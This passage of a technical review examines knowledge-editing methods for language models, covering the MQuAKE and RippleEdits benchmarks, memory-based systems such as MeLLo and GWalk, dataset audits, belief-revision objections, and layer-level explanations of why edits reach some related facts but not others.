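The unedited models scored above 98 per cent on average in this test, so it probably used only questions they could already answer, and its results can't be compared directly with those of 2023. A single AlphaEdit change to Qwen3-8B carried through to the multi-step answer more than half the time, which seems inconsistent with the idea that weight edits only ever produce isolated answers. In both studies, performance fell steeply as the number of edits per question increased.

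### Keeping the edits outside the model

Zhong, Wu and colleagues also proposed a workaround called MeLLo (Memory-based Editing for Large Language Models), which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as a sentence in an external list. A prompt with worked examples gets the model to break the question into smaller ones. For each one, the model gives a provisional answer, and a search program fetches the stored sentence most similar to the smaller question. If that sentence contradicts the provisional answer, the model adopts the sentence. Otherwise, it keeps its own answer.

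The paper works through a question about the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The model first names Jared Kushner as the husband. The search returns an irrelevant sentence about David Cameron's marriage, so the model keeps that answer. The model next says that Kushner is a citizen of the United States, but the search returns "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada", and the model switches to Canada. Finally, it gives Ottawa as Canada's capital. The search returns an edit that moves the capital of the United States to Seattle, which doesn't contradict Ottawa, so Ottawa is the final answer.

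The scores below are percentages on the corrected counterfactual subset, by the number of items whose edits are in force together.

| Model and method | 1 item | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J, MeLLo | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, MeLLo | 38.7 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

MeLLo did even better on the real changes. Using it, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored 91.1 per cent with one item's edit in memory and 85.5 per cent with all of them. Much of the decline on the counterfactual items comes from the search, which found everything the question needed 88.1 per cent of the time when the memory held one item's edits, but only 59.7 per cent when it held the edits for 3,000 items.

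Later systems keep the list and try to improve the search or the reasoning. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) stores each edit with the simple question it answers, so that the program can match a new question to a stored one. To handle irrelevant search results, *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) adds up to two unneeded facts for every needed one and trains the model to decide which facts apply before it reasons from them. Qwen2.5-7B, another small Alibaba model, reached 90.2 per cent after this training.

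*MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from MQuAKE's, despite the shared surname) introduced GWalk, which stores edits as triples in a graph instead of as sentences. The model reduces the question to a subject and a list of relations, and the program looks these up in turn. For the Pearlman question, the subject would be Lou Pearlman and the relations would be citizenship and capital. The graph would return India for citizenship and then Taloga for capital. If the graph has no matching edit for a step, the model answers that step from its own knowledge. On one corrected version of the benchmark, with all 6,334 items edited, GWalk scored 56.6 per cent on Vicuna-7B and MeLLo scored 6.8 per cent.

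A high score for such a system is little evidence of whether a falsehood planted in the weights would change the model's other beliefs, because the system leaves the weights unchanged. Without the list, the model will again answer that Pearlman was American. In the GWalk example, both facts behind "Taloga" come from the graph, and the model only parses the question. For the WALL-E question, it would also supply James Watt's employer, which no edit changed. These systems test whether a model can split up a question and accept the facts it is given, which is useful for keeping a deployed model up to date.

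MeLLo provides a useful control for the weight-editing experiments. With one item's edits in MeLLo's list, GPT-J answered 38.9 per cent of the questions, almost the same as the 39.5 per cent it answered without any edits. So GPT-J could use these false facts about as well as true ones when it received them as text, one step at a time. Its much lower scores after MEMIT can't be explained by GPT-J being too weak to follow the chains, or by the new facts being too strange.

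A model may reach the correct final answer through wrong intermediate steps, particularly when the answer is a continent or a language. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if every intermediate answer is also correct. *CaKE* (2025) reports it alongside the usual score. The measure requires a model to write out its steps, so it can't be applied to a weight-edited model that answers directly, where checking the steps would be most informative.

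### Faulty items and corrected scores

MQuAKE became the standard test for this problem before anyone had thoroughly checked it for errors. *MQuAKE-Remastered* found several kinds of error, the largest of which arise when edits from different items are applied together.

Two items in the 3,000-item subset depend on the official language of Helsinki. One changes it to Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien, so the expected answer to who created it is Tolkien. The other keeps the language as Finnish but changes its creator to William Shakespeare. With both items' edits in memory, a system that applies them consistently will answer Tolkien to both questions, and the second answer will be marked wrong. When all 3,000 items are edited, 998 of them, about a third, have this kind of conflict. A few edits also contradict each other directly. For example, one item changes the maker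 of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo, and two others change it to Fiat.

Edits can also make the listed answers wrong for items that are supposed to stay unedited. If one item makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, the answer to an unedited question about his country's continent is still listed as Asia. With 100 items edited, this problem affects 67 per cent of the counterfactual subset and 76 per cent of MQuAKE-T. It doesn't affect the original results, because Zhong, Wu and colleagues scored only the edited items. But it matters for checking that a method leaves other knowledge alone, which Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue everyone should do.

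Some questions are themselves faulty. One item is meant to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions ask for Mohler's own religion, so an edit to his employer is irrelevant to the question as worded. The audit found 672 items in the subset in which every version leaves out part of the chain, plus four duplicates.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues confirmed the findings and released a corrected subset in September 2024, which removes the conflicts between edited items. The correction barely changed the results for items edited one at a time. ROME's multi-step score on GPT-J went from 7.6 to 7.4 per cent, and MEMIT's from 8.1 to 7.0. With 3,000 items edited at once, MEMIT's score with written-out reasoning rose from 1.8 to 5.4 per cent, so flaws in the dataset probably caused some of its apparent collapse at scale.

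The corrected subset still has 633 items with incomplete questions, which may well lower the scores of edited models more than those of unedited ones. An unedited model can answer the shortened Mohler question correctly if he shares his employer's religion, but editing the employer changes the expected answer, and nothing in the question indicates this. These items can't explain the main result, though. Even if the unedited GPT-J had answered all 633 correctly and the MEMIT-edited model none, removing them would leave the unedited model at about 25 per cent and the edited one at about 9, still a large drop.

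Correcting the dataset changes scores more for memory-based systems. *MQuAKE-Remastered* rewrites all the questions and, for each item, hides any stored edit that would conflict with the expected answer. With 1,000 items edited, GWalk on Vicuna-7B scored 36.1 per cent on the original subset, 41.0 on the September 2024 version and 57.4 on the remastered one. MeLLo scored between 14 and 15 per cent on all three. MeLLo usually fails for reasons unrelated to the faulty items, so they had mainly lowered the scores of better methods.

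They may also have made some methods look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues' *RIPPLECOT* puts retrieved edits in the prompt along with worked examples taken from MQuAKE. They report a score of 79.9 per cent for GPT-J with 3,000 items edited, and the scores they reprint for other methods match those from the original edition of the benchmark. If they also used that edition's items, a system that found and applied every relevant edit should have missed many of the 998 conflicted ones, so faithful retrieval alone would hardly explain a score near 80 per cent.

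Zhong, Lu and colleagues raise a related worry about systems that train on one part of MQuAKE and are tested on another, since the whole benchmark has only 37 relations. PokeMQA trains some of its components this way. On Vicuna-7B, it correctly answered 30.8 per cent of the edited items from its training portion and 3.3 per cent of those from the test portion. The test items are harder, as GWalk also fell from 62.1 to 44.6 per cent without this training, but the gap for PokeMQA is far wider. Qwen2.5-7B's 90.2 per cent also came after training on MQuAKE items, though not the ones in the test.

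Even a flawless version of MQuAKE would cover only consequences that a chain of triples can express. It can include a question about the capital of Pearlman's country, but not one like the question about the bakery's maintenance budget, where the model must infer that the edited fact is relevant. It also follows a single path from each edit and leaves out the other facts about the same subject, including many only one step away.

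## RippleEdits: which related facts change, and which ought to

The musician Prince had a sister, Tyka Nelson. Suppose an edit gives him another sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model's answer about who Carminowe's siblings are should then change, but its answer about the name of Prince's sister should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* to test for both. They define an edit's ripple effect as the set of facts that a model has to add, change or delete because of it, and call the size of that set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a more severe edit than giving Prince a sibling, because it would change more facts, such as which country the Colosseum is in.

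### The six criteria

RippleEdits tests facts within two steps of the edited fact's subject or object.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow from the meaning of the relation change too | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The model can combine the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
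| Compositionality II | The model can reach the edit from a different subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under the subject's other names | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Other answers to the same question remain correct | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Independent facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother is who she was |

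Both kinds of composition are two-step questions like those in MQuAKE. The edited fact is the first step in compositionality I and the last step in compositionality II.

### From Wikidata to test questions

RippleEdits uses 54 relations from Wikidata, each with a sentence template and a list of the other relations that depend on it. Changing someone's mother, for example, may change their siblings, aunts and uncles. A handwritten rule gives the new answer for each dependent relation, and these answers are used to test logical generalisation. Facts about the subject that are not on the list are used to test relation specificity. For the composition questions, a program looks up Wikidata facts about the new object, or facts that have the edited subject as their object.

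The benchmark has 4,000 edits according to the paper's breakdown, although the abstract says 5,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent facts that Wikidata's editors added or changed after July 2022, so the older models could not have learned them. Another 1,000 change random facts, and 1,000 change facts about popular subjects, defined as those whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. The researchers made the random and popular edits false by replacing each fact's object with another of the same type. For example, they changed Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average.

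To make the test fair to each model, Cohen and colleagues kept an edit only if the model gave the new fact when asked directly, and a question only if the model already knew the other facts needed to answer it. Before asking about Prince's new siblings, for instance, they would check that the model knew the relevant members of the new relative's family. For GPT-2 XL, 29 per cent of the questions about recent facts and 71 per cent of those about popular ones remained. For GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, the figures were 55 and 94 per cent.

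The researchers also inspected 200 questions by hand and judged all of them sound, meaning that the subject, relation and object had matching types. No question asked for the capital of a person, for example. The check did not cover whether the expected answer followed from the edit.

### How the methods scored

The weight-editing tests used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA (7 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). For comparison, the researchers also put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". They tested GPT-3 only this way, because its weights are not public. An answer counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens.

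The first three columns of figures below show percentages for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts. The last three columns break down MEMIT's results.

| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | MEMIT, recent | MEMIT, random | MEMIT, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 21.8 | 58.4 | 6.7 |
| Compositionality I | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 30.3 | 30.5 | 45.2 |
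| Compositionality II | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 21.2 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 24.3 |

Of these, ROME and MEMIT did worst on logical generalisation, and MEND did worst on the two kinds of composition. Alias scores were at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. The weight edits averaged between 38 and 66 per cent over all six criteria, depending on the model and the facts, and the high alias scores raise these averages.

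Popular facts were especially hard to change consistently. ROME's score for logical generalisation on GPT-J was 53.8 per cent for random facts and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that severity explains this, since Wikidata holds about 115 facts on the average popular subject and 13 on the average random one. MEMIT's preservation score was instead higher for popular facts, at 100 per cent against 20 per cent for random ones, but there was only about one preservation question for every two edits, so those figures rest on little data. MEMIT also scored only 21.8 per cent on the logical consequences of the recent facts, which were true, so falsity cannot be the whole reason that the consequences of the other edits failed to appear.

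Stating the fact in the prompt worked much better, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on average with LLaMA and by more than 10 with GPT-NeoX. On popular facts, LLaMA scored 22.0 per cent on logical generalisation after a ROME edit and 57.2 with the prompt. On relation specificity, it scored 20.6 after the edit and 78.0 with the prompt. As with MeLLo on MQuAKE, the model could draw many of these consequences from a sentence in the prompt. Even so, GPT-3 scored only 31.0 per cent on logical generalisation for popular facts. In a sample of 100 such questions, it declined to answer 49 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for LLaMA.

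ROME's average score also rose with model size, across models from 345 million to 20 billion weights. However, LLaMA with the fact in its prompt did nearly as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many weights.

The researchers classified 200 failures for each combination of model and method. After ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of failures, wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery" in 45 per cent, and gave a wrong name or unrelated text in 34.5 per cent. For GPT-2 XL the shares were 27, 31 and 42 per cent. In most failures, then, the edit had changed the model's answer to the related question. The sample seems to include questions whose answers should have stayed the same, and a model cannot fail those by giving the old answer. The share of old answers is therefore probably higher among questions that called for a change.

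Some of the successes may be mere repetition. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a second network to produce edits that spread, found that 31.9 per cent of the propagation questions in its test set had an answer that appeared word for word in the edit. The question about the founder of Paisley Park Records is one of these, because its answer is also Carminowe. A model that had only become more likely to write "Carminowe" would get it right.

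Newer weight-editing methods also score low on logical generalisation. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces a method of the same name, tested 100 edits to popular facts. On logical generalisation, AlphaEdit scored 21.0 per cent, MEMIT 18.8 and SUIT 25.7. All three scored zero on compositionality II. MEMIT had scored 21.2 per cent there on GPT-2 XL, so the zeros may reflect a shortage of usable questions or a problem with the scoring. AlphaEdit got all the alias and preservation questions right. MEMIT got only 13.1 per cent of the alias questions right, whereas the original study had found 100 per cent for popular facts on GPT-2 XL. Scores on this benchmark clearly depend a good deal on the model and the set-up, but logical generalisation was low in each of these tests.

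### What ought to follow from a false fact?

The expected answers for logical generalisation are also the easiest to dispute. If siblings share a mother, then once Carminowe is Prince's sibling, either Prince gets Carminowe's mother or Carminowe gets Prince's, and the edit doesn't determine which. In the example of relation specificity, Prince's mother stays the same. But the example rule that Cohen and colleagues give for the sibling relation derives a person's mother from the sibling's mother, which would give Prince a different mother.

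Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the difficulty is general. Philosophers who study belief revision have long disagreed about which old beliefs a rational person should give up when a new one contradicts them. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible addresses and little reason to prefer one.

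The stranger the implanted claim, the less clear it is which related facts should change. If a model is edited to say that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can say whether it should also answer that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. A researcher might still want to implant such a claim because it is a hard test of an editing method.

The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law shows how a false fact can settle some consequences and not others. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius *r* around a star of mass *M*, the time for one orbit would be

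T = 2π*r*² / √(*kM*),

where *k* is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. The claim fixes the exponent but not *k*, and the measured gravitational constant cannot simply take its place, because it has different units. If *k* is such that the Sun pulls on the Earth exactly as hard as it does now, the Earth's year stays the same. The year on Mars would still grow from about 1.9 Earth years to 2.3, since T now increases with the square of the distance. With another value of *k*, the Earth's year changes as well. And because circular orbits are unstable under such a law, a careful physicist might reply that there would be no lasting years at all. A grader could fairly expect the new ratio between the two planets' years, but not a particular length for the Earth's.

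People with different prior beliefs can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues point out that judging an edited model's conclusions therefore requires knowing its other beliefs, and that earlier work on editing had not examined these. Many consequences are also probabilistic. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could disagree about how much.

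An edit also comes without a source or context. Someone told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and whether the tower had been moved. A model that talks to the public might be right to reject the claim, but researchers who implant a falsehood want the model to accept it, so they count the rejection as a failure. Even a clear failure can have several possible causes. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the many people with different beliefs who wrote its training text.

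In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) state the objection in logical terms. They call the old facts that stay true throughout an edit its deduction anchor. Suppose an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. An anchor containing "Tokyo is in Japan" implies that the tower is now in Japan, while one containing "the Eiffel Tower is in France" implies that Tokyo is now in France. Each old fact is compatible with the edit by itself, but keeping both produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows in classical logic. Liu and colleagues argue that RippleEdits has this problem because it implicitly keeps every old fact that does not directly conflict with the edit.

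They also looked for signs of this uncertainty in models by prompting them with statements of the form "A is located near to B", where A and B were cities in different countries, and asking which country A was in. The statements made the models less certain of the answer, and the effect appeared larger in models that reason better. On this view, "unknown" is sometimes a sensible answer after an edit, even though RippleEdits counts it as wrong. That might explain some of GPT-3's poor score on logical generalisation.

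### An ideal reasoner as the standard

One way to settle what should follow from an edit is to build a small world and work out the right answers in advance. Hase and colleagues wrote a program that generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people, places and other things from Wikidata. Some facts in this world depend on others, so where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. The corpus also contains sentences with "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". They trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised over 90 per cent of the 100,000 basic facts.

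They then compared this model with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The ideal reasoner treats every sentence as an observation and counts. The probability that a person studied at a given place is

(1 + sentences naming that place) / (sum of the same quantity over all places).

For a fact that depends on another, it averages over the possibilities:

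p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | place of study) × p(place of study),

where the sum runs over all places of study. An edit counts as a batch of new sentences, either 1,000 of them or just enough to make the new fact at least 95 per cent probable. Say the new evidence makes it 95 per cent likely that someone went to a university where 60 per cent of students become politicians, and 10 per cent of people from elsewhere do. The probability that this person is a politician is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5 per cent.

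In one test, the researchers edited the model to say that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. The ideal reasoner changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not. The edited model completed the original sentence with the new university, but it did not accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

The edits used a light form of finetuning. Like ROME, it adds a rank-one matrix to each selected weight matrix, but it finds that matrix by training. The table covers only the test cases, out of 5,000, in which the ideal reasoner changes its answer about the dependent fact. It shows the percentage of the model's answers that matched the ideal reasoner's.

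| Fact tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| The same relation for another subject | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98 | 98 |

The edits succeeded and did not affect other subjects, but they almost never changed the dependent fact as they should have. The average gap between the model's probability for that fact and the ideal probability widened from 0.34 to 0.59. The model also gave incoherent probabilities to a statement and its negation, but it had done so before any edit.

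This looks like the clearest case yet of an isolated answer, because the researchers had an exact standard for what should follow from the edit. But the result is less general than it looks. The model was tiny, and memorising each person's occupation was enough to fit the corpus, so it may never have learned that occupations depended on education. Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better. Their ideal reasoner is also only one of several possible ones, because they had to decide which old evidence should still count after the edit. Its formula infers Coates's occupation from her education and gives no special weight to sentences about her own job. Someone who had often read that Coates was a Hollywood producer might reasonably go on believing it after learning that she had attended a different university.

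### Narrower tests and fuller worlds

Another reply is to test only strict logical consequences. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, whatever else is true. An edit must also hold under the subject's other names, if those names still refer to the same person. If the questions include such cases, disputed answers cannot explain all of the low scores on logical generalisation. The sibling relation is one of the researchers' own examples.

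The restriction leaves little to test, though. Liu and colleagues note that if no old facts may be assumed, an edit implies only restatements of itself. Even inferring the professions of Prince's siblings requires assuming that Carminowe's profession hasn't changed. Most interesting consequences, including the bakery's maintenance budget, need many such assumptions.

The alternative is to supply the assumptions, which Slocum and colleagues give as one reason for writing a universe context. The context can state, for example, whether the length of the year changes under the new law of gravity. Liu and colleagues had earlier paired each edit from CounterFact with a short description of an event that would make it true. A language model then wrote five questions about each event, including one that the description didn't settle, for which the correct answer was "I don't know".

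With the description in its prompt, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.739 out of 1 for answering the other questions consistently with the event, compared with 0.347 for the unedited model. ROME and MEMIT, which had to insert the description as a series of triples, scored about the same as the unedited model, at 0.344 and 0.342. Self-Edit, a finetuning method in which the model trains on questions and answers it has written about the event, reached 0.523. A fuller description therefore helped only when the method could use it. The Self-Edit model still had difficulty recognising what did not follow from the event, identifying only 32 per cent of the undecided questions.

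### Writing the consequences into the model

If an edit does not spread by itself, an editor can work out its consequences and insert them too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with logical rules. A program searched Wikidata for relations that tend to go together and produced 3,120 candidate rules. For example, a person's nationality often matches the country of their birth city. A language model then classified the rules by how generally they held, and the researchers kept those labeled true or usually true, about 180 in their comparison of rule sets.

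Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. One rule is that a person's mother is their father's spouse, so the program gives the model the prompt "The spouse of Carol is", which the model completes with "Mary". The editor then inserts both facts together, that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B on popular facts from RippleEdits. MEMIT-Merge is a version of MEMIT that better handles several edits about one subject, and LoRA finetunes a model by training small matrices added to the original weights.

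| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalisation | Composition | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 38.0 |
| MEMIT with rules | 90.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8 | 19.3 | 33.2 | 40.1 |
| MEMIT-Merge with rules | 98.2 | 61.5 | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 23.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 |
| LoRA with rules | 99.9 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 48.2 |

The large gain in logical generalisation is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers looked for rules about the relations that RippleEdits tests and then inserted the answers as further edits. Composition improved much less. The experiment shows that editing methods can store an edit's consequences when researchers supply them, but it doesn't show that the model can infer those consequences itself.

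The expected answers in RippleEdits come from Wikidata, so a model that has learned a different city for a university will get a question about a graduate's location wrong even if its reasoning is correct. Dong and colleagues therefore removed questions whose intermediate facts the model had not learned. Without rules, MEMIT-Merge's score for logical generalisation barely moved, from 19.3 to 19.5 per cent, so missing knowledge was not the main problem. When they instead stated the intermediate fact in the prompt, the composition score rose from 33.2 to 68.4 per cent, but logical generalisation reached only 33.1 per cent. Much of the failure on two-step questions thus seems to come from not retrieving the second fact at the right moment. For logical generalisation, supplying the fact in the prompt was usually not enough.

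Rules do not remove the ambiguity about which facts should change after an edit. Under a rule that siblings share a father, an edit that makes two people siblings could change either person's father, depending on which of them was adopted into the other's family. ChainEdit can represent both versions and leave the choice to the user. Its rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother is usually true, but the spouse may be a stepmother. With more rules, each edit triggers further edits, and Dong and colleagues warn that their number could grow exponentially.

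Adding edits also creates more opportunities for damage. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed took their new values, but 64.7 per cent of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. For AlphaEdit, the second figure was 71.2 per cent; the facts it protects do not necessarily include an edit's close neighbours.

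Their own method, JNO, chooses the new values for the edited fact and its consequences together. It penalises large changes to facts whose keys overlap with those of protected neighbours, and discourages very different values for facts with similar keys. If the planned values still fail to produce the right answers, JNO rejects the edit, as it did for 3.7 per cent of requests to Llama-3-8B.

On 839 popular facts, JNO scored 72.1 per cent on logical generalisation, compared with 53.8 for ROME, 58.3 for MEMIT, 60.5 for AlphaEdit and 62.7 for AlphaEdit with ChainEdit's rules. These scores include refused edits. The other methods scored far higher than in earlier studies because Huang and colleagues gave every method the consequences of each edit to insert, along with the edit itself. JNO's advantage was larger on facts that should stay the same, where it scored 72.4 per cent to AlphaEdit's 55.7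 on relation specificity, and 63.8 to 41.4 on preservation. Even with a list of what to change and what to protect, JNO got more than a quarter of the answers wrong on each of the three criteria.

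## Why weight edits reach some related facts and not others

Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford in a model. The model may then use the new fact when asked for the mayor of Spain's capital, but still answer "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country, even though the edit implies "Hartford" there too. Researchers' two main explanations for this unevenness are the order in which a model's layers look up facts and how much two facts depend on the same weights.

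### The order of the layers

The question about the mayor contains the word "Spain" and uses the edited fact as its first step. The question about Picasso uses the edited fact as its second step, after the model has worked out Spain by itself. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to trace how GPT-J does this. This technique treats the activation at a middle layer as if it came from the last layer, which gives a probability for every word at that point.

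At the last token of a two-step question, the unstated subject (here "Spain") was most readable in layers 15 to 17 of the model's 28, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When the question named the subject, the subject showed no such peak before the answer. The researchers scaled each curve from 0 to 1, so the peaks show in which layers a word was most readable, not how probable it became.

They then tested whether the model needs the unstated subject to reach the answer. They made the smallest change to the activation that would suppress the words for that subject without affecting other words. In layers 17 to 19, this lowered the probability of the final answer, while suppressing an irrelevant word had no significant effect. In a similar test on the feed-forward parts alone, they found an effect in layers 17 to 21.

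This would explain why the edit doesn't change the answer to the Picasso question. MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and ROME usually changes layer 5. Those layers run before the model has derived "Spain" from the question, so the edited weights never receive the key that would retrieve Hartford. "Spain" forms in later layers, whose weights still lead to Madrid.

If so, edits should work much better when the edited fact is the first step of a two-step question. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, a method from the same family as ROME and MEMIT. After the edits, GPT-J answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9 per cent when it came second. Before editing, it had scored 50.6 and 41.7 per cent on the two sets, presumably with the old answers counted as correct, so the second set was not much harder to begin with.

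IFMET edits the early layers as usual and then edits later layers with a two-step prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On MQuAKE questions whose edited facts come late in the chain, it scored 33.4 per cent without written reasoning, compared with 6.5 per cent for PMET. The edited model also gave the old answer in 24.3 per cent of cases, down from 41.9 per cent.

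The gain depended on both the later layers and the two-step prompts. On a smaller set of questions, IFMET scored 28.4 per cent and PMET 15.9. Editing the later layers with one-step prompts gave 17.7, and editing early layers with two-step prompts gave 15.1. However, IFMET's prompts came from MQuAKE's facts, so some may resemble the test questions. Its scores could be lower on chains unlike those in its prompts.

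### Repeating the edit in later layers

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, a study from January 2026, tested the same idea by moving a ROME edit from layer to layer in GPT-J. It used 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact was the first step and 359 in which it was the second. The prompt included example answers to encourage the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers also placed copies of the edit in several layers together. They calculated each copy as if it were the only one, then loaded all the changed layers into the model.

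All figures are percentages. The second column shows how often the model gave the new fact when asked a reworded direct question, for the edits in the second-step set. The last column shows how often the model still preferred the true object for neighbouring subjects, based on 100 CounterFact records.

| Edited layers | Edited fact, reworded | Two-step, edited fact first | Two-step, edited fact second | Neighbouring subjects |
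|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.7 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 72.1 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 52.6 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 28.1 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 88.5 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 89.4 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 91.6 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Moving a single edit to later layers lowers accuracy on first-step questions and raises it on second-step ones, as the layer-order account predicts. The rise is small, partly because late edits often fail even on direct questions. ROME retrieves the new value through the subject's key, and rewording a sentence changes that key more in later layers. The average cosine similarity between the keys for the original and reworded sentences fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Depth has a much larger effect when second-step accuracy is divided by accuracy on reworded direct questions.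 That ratio was about a twentieth at layer 5 and more than a third at layer 20.

Six copies of the edit raised second-step accuracy from 3.9 to 39.8 per cent, but the gain is doubtful evidence for the layer-order account. With six copies, the model also preferred the new object on 83 per cent of prompts about neighbouring subjects, where that object was wrong (last column). When the edited fact is the second step, the new object is the correct final answer, so a model can get the Picasso question right merely by producing "Hartford" too readily, as with "Carminowe" in RippleEdits.

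Two other results suggest that this happened at least some of the time. On the same second-step questions, the model got more final answers right even though its accuracy on the unedited first facts that lead to those answers fell from 74.9 to 50.1 per cent. Accuracy did not improve on first-step questions, for which the new object is not the answer. This objection applies somewhat less to IFMET, because it also raised accuracy on questions whose edited facts come early in the chain, from PMET's 12.1 per cent to 20.2 per cent.

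The researchers also measured how often the new object displaced a correct answer. For example, if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. After edits at layer 5, the model got 85 first-step questions right, and 121 once the researchers removed the new object from its possible answers. For the unedited model, the figures were 121 and 125. (These counts don't match the accuracies in the table, so the scoring must have differed.) The edited model seems to have followed the chain on many of the questions it got wrong, but the new object had become so probable that it came out first. With six copies, the new object displaced 56 per cent of the answers that would otherwise have been right.

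### The old fact survives

An edit that makes "Hartford" the most probable answer does not necessarily remove "Madrid". In the January 2026 study, the old answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46 per cent of cases. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, a separate team from the one behind IFMET, investigated whether such remnants pull multi-step answers back to their old values. They measured what remains of a fact with a Retain Score,

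RS = (D − μ) / σ,

where D is the raw score that the model gives the old object before scores become probabilities, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all tokens. A value of 10 means that the old object is ten standard deviations above the average token.

In the unedited GPT-J, most facts scored between 10 and 15. After ROME edits, many old facts still scored between 5 and 10. The higher the score, the more often the model gave the old answer to a multi-step question and the less often it gave the new one. This pattern alone is not conclusive because the researchers added up the scores of all the edits in a question. A high total may partly reflect a larger number of edits, which makes a question harder anyway.

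Their method, KELE, tests this more directly. When it searches for the new value vector, it penalizes ranking the old object near the top. The table gives percentages for GPT-J, averaged over three ways of prompting, except for the last column, which is from CounterFact.

| Method | New answer, multi-step | Old answer, multi-step | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.5 | 35.2 | 83.0 |
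| ROME | 14.6 | 18.4 | 78.9 |
| KELE | 24.0 | 13.0 | 76.4 |

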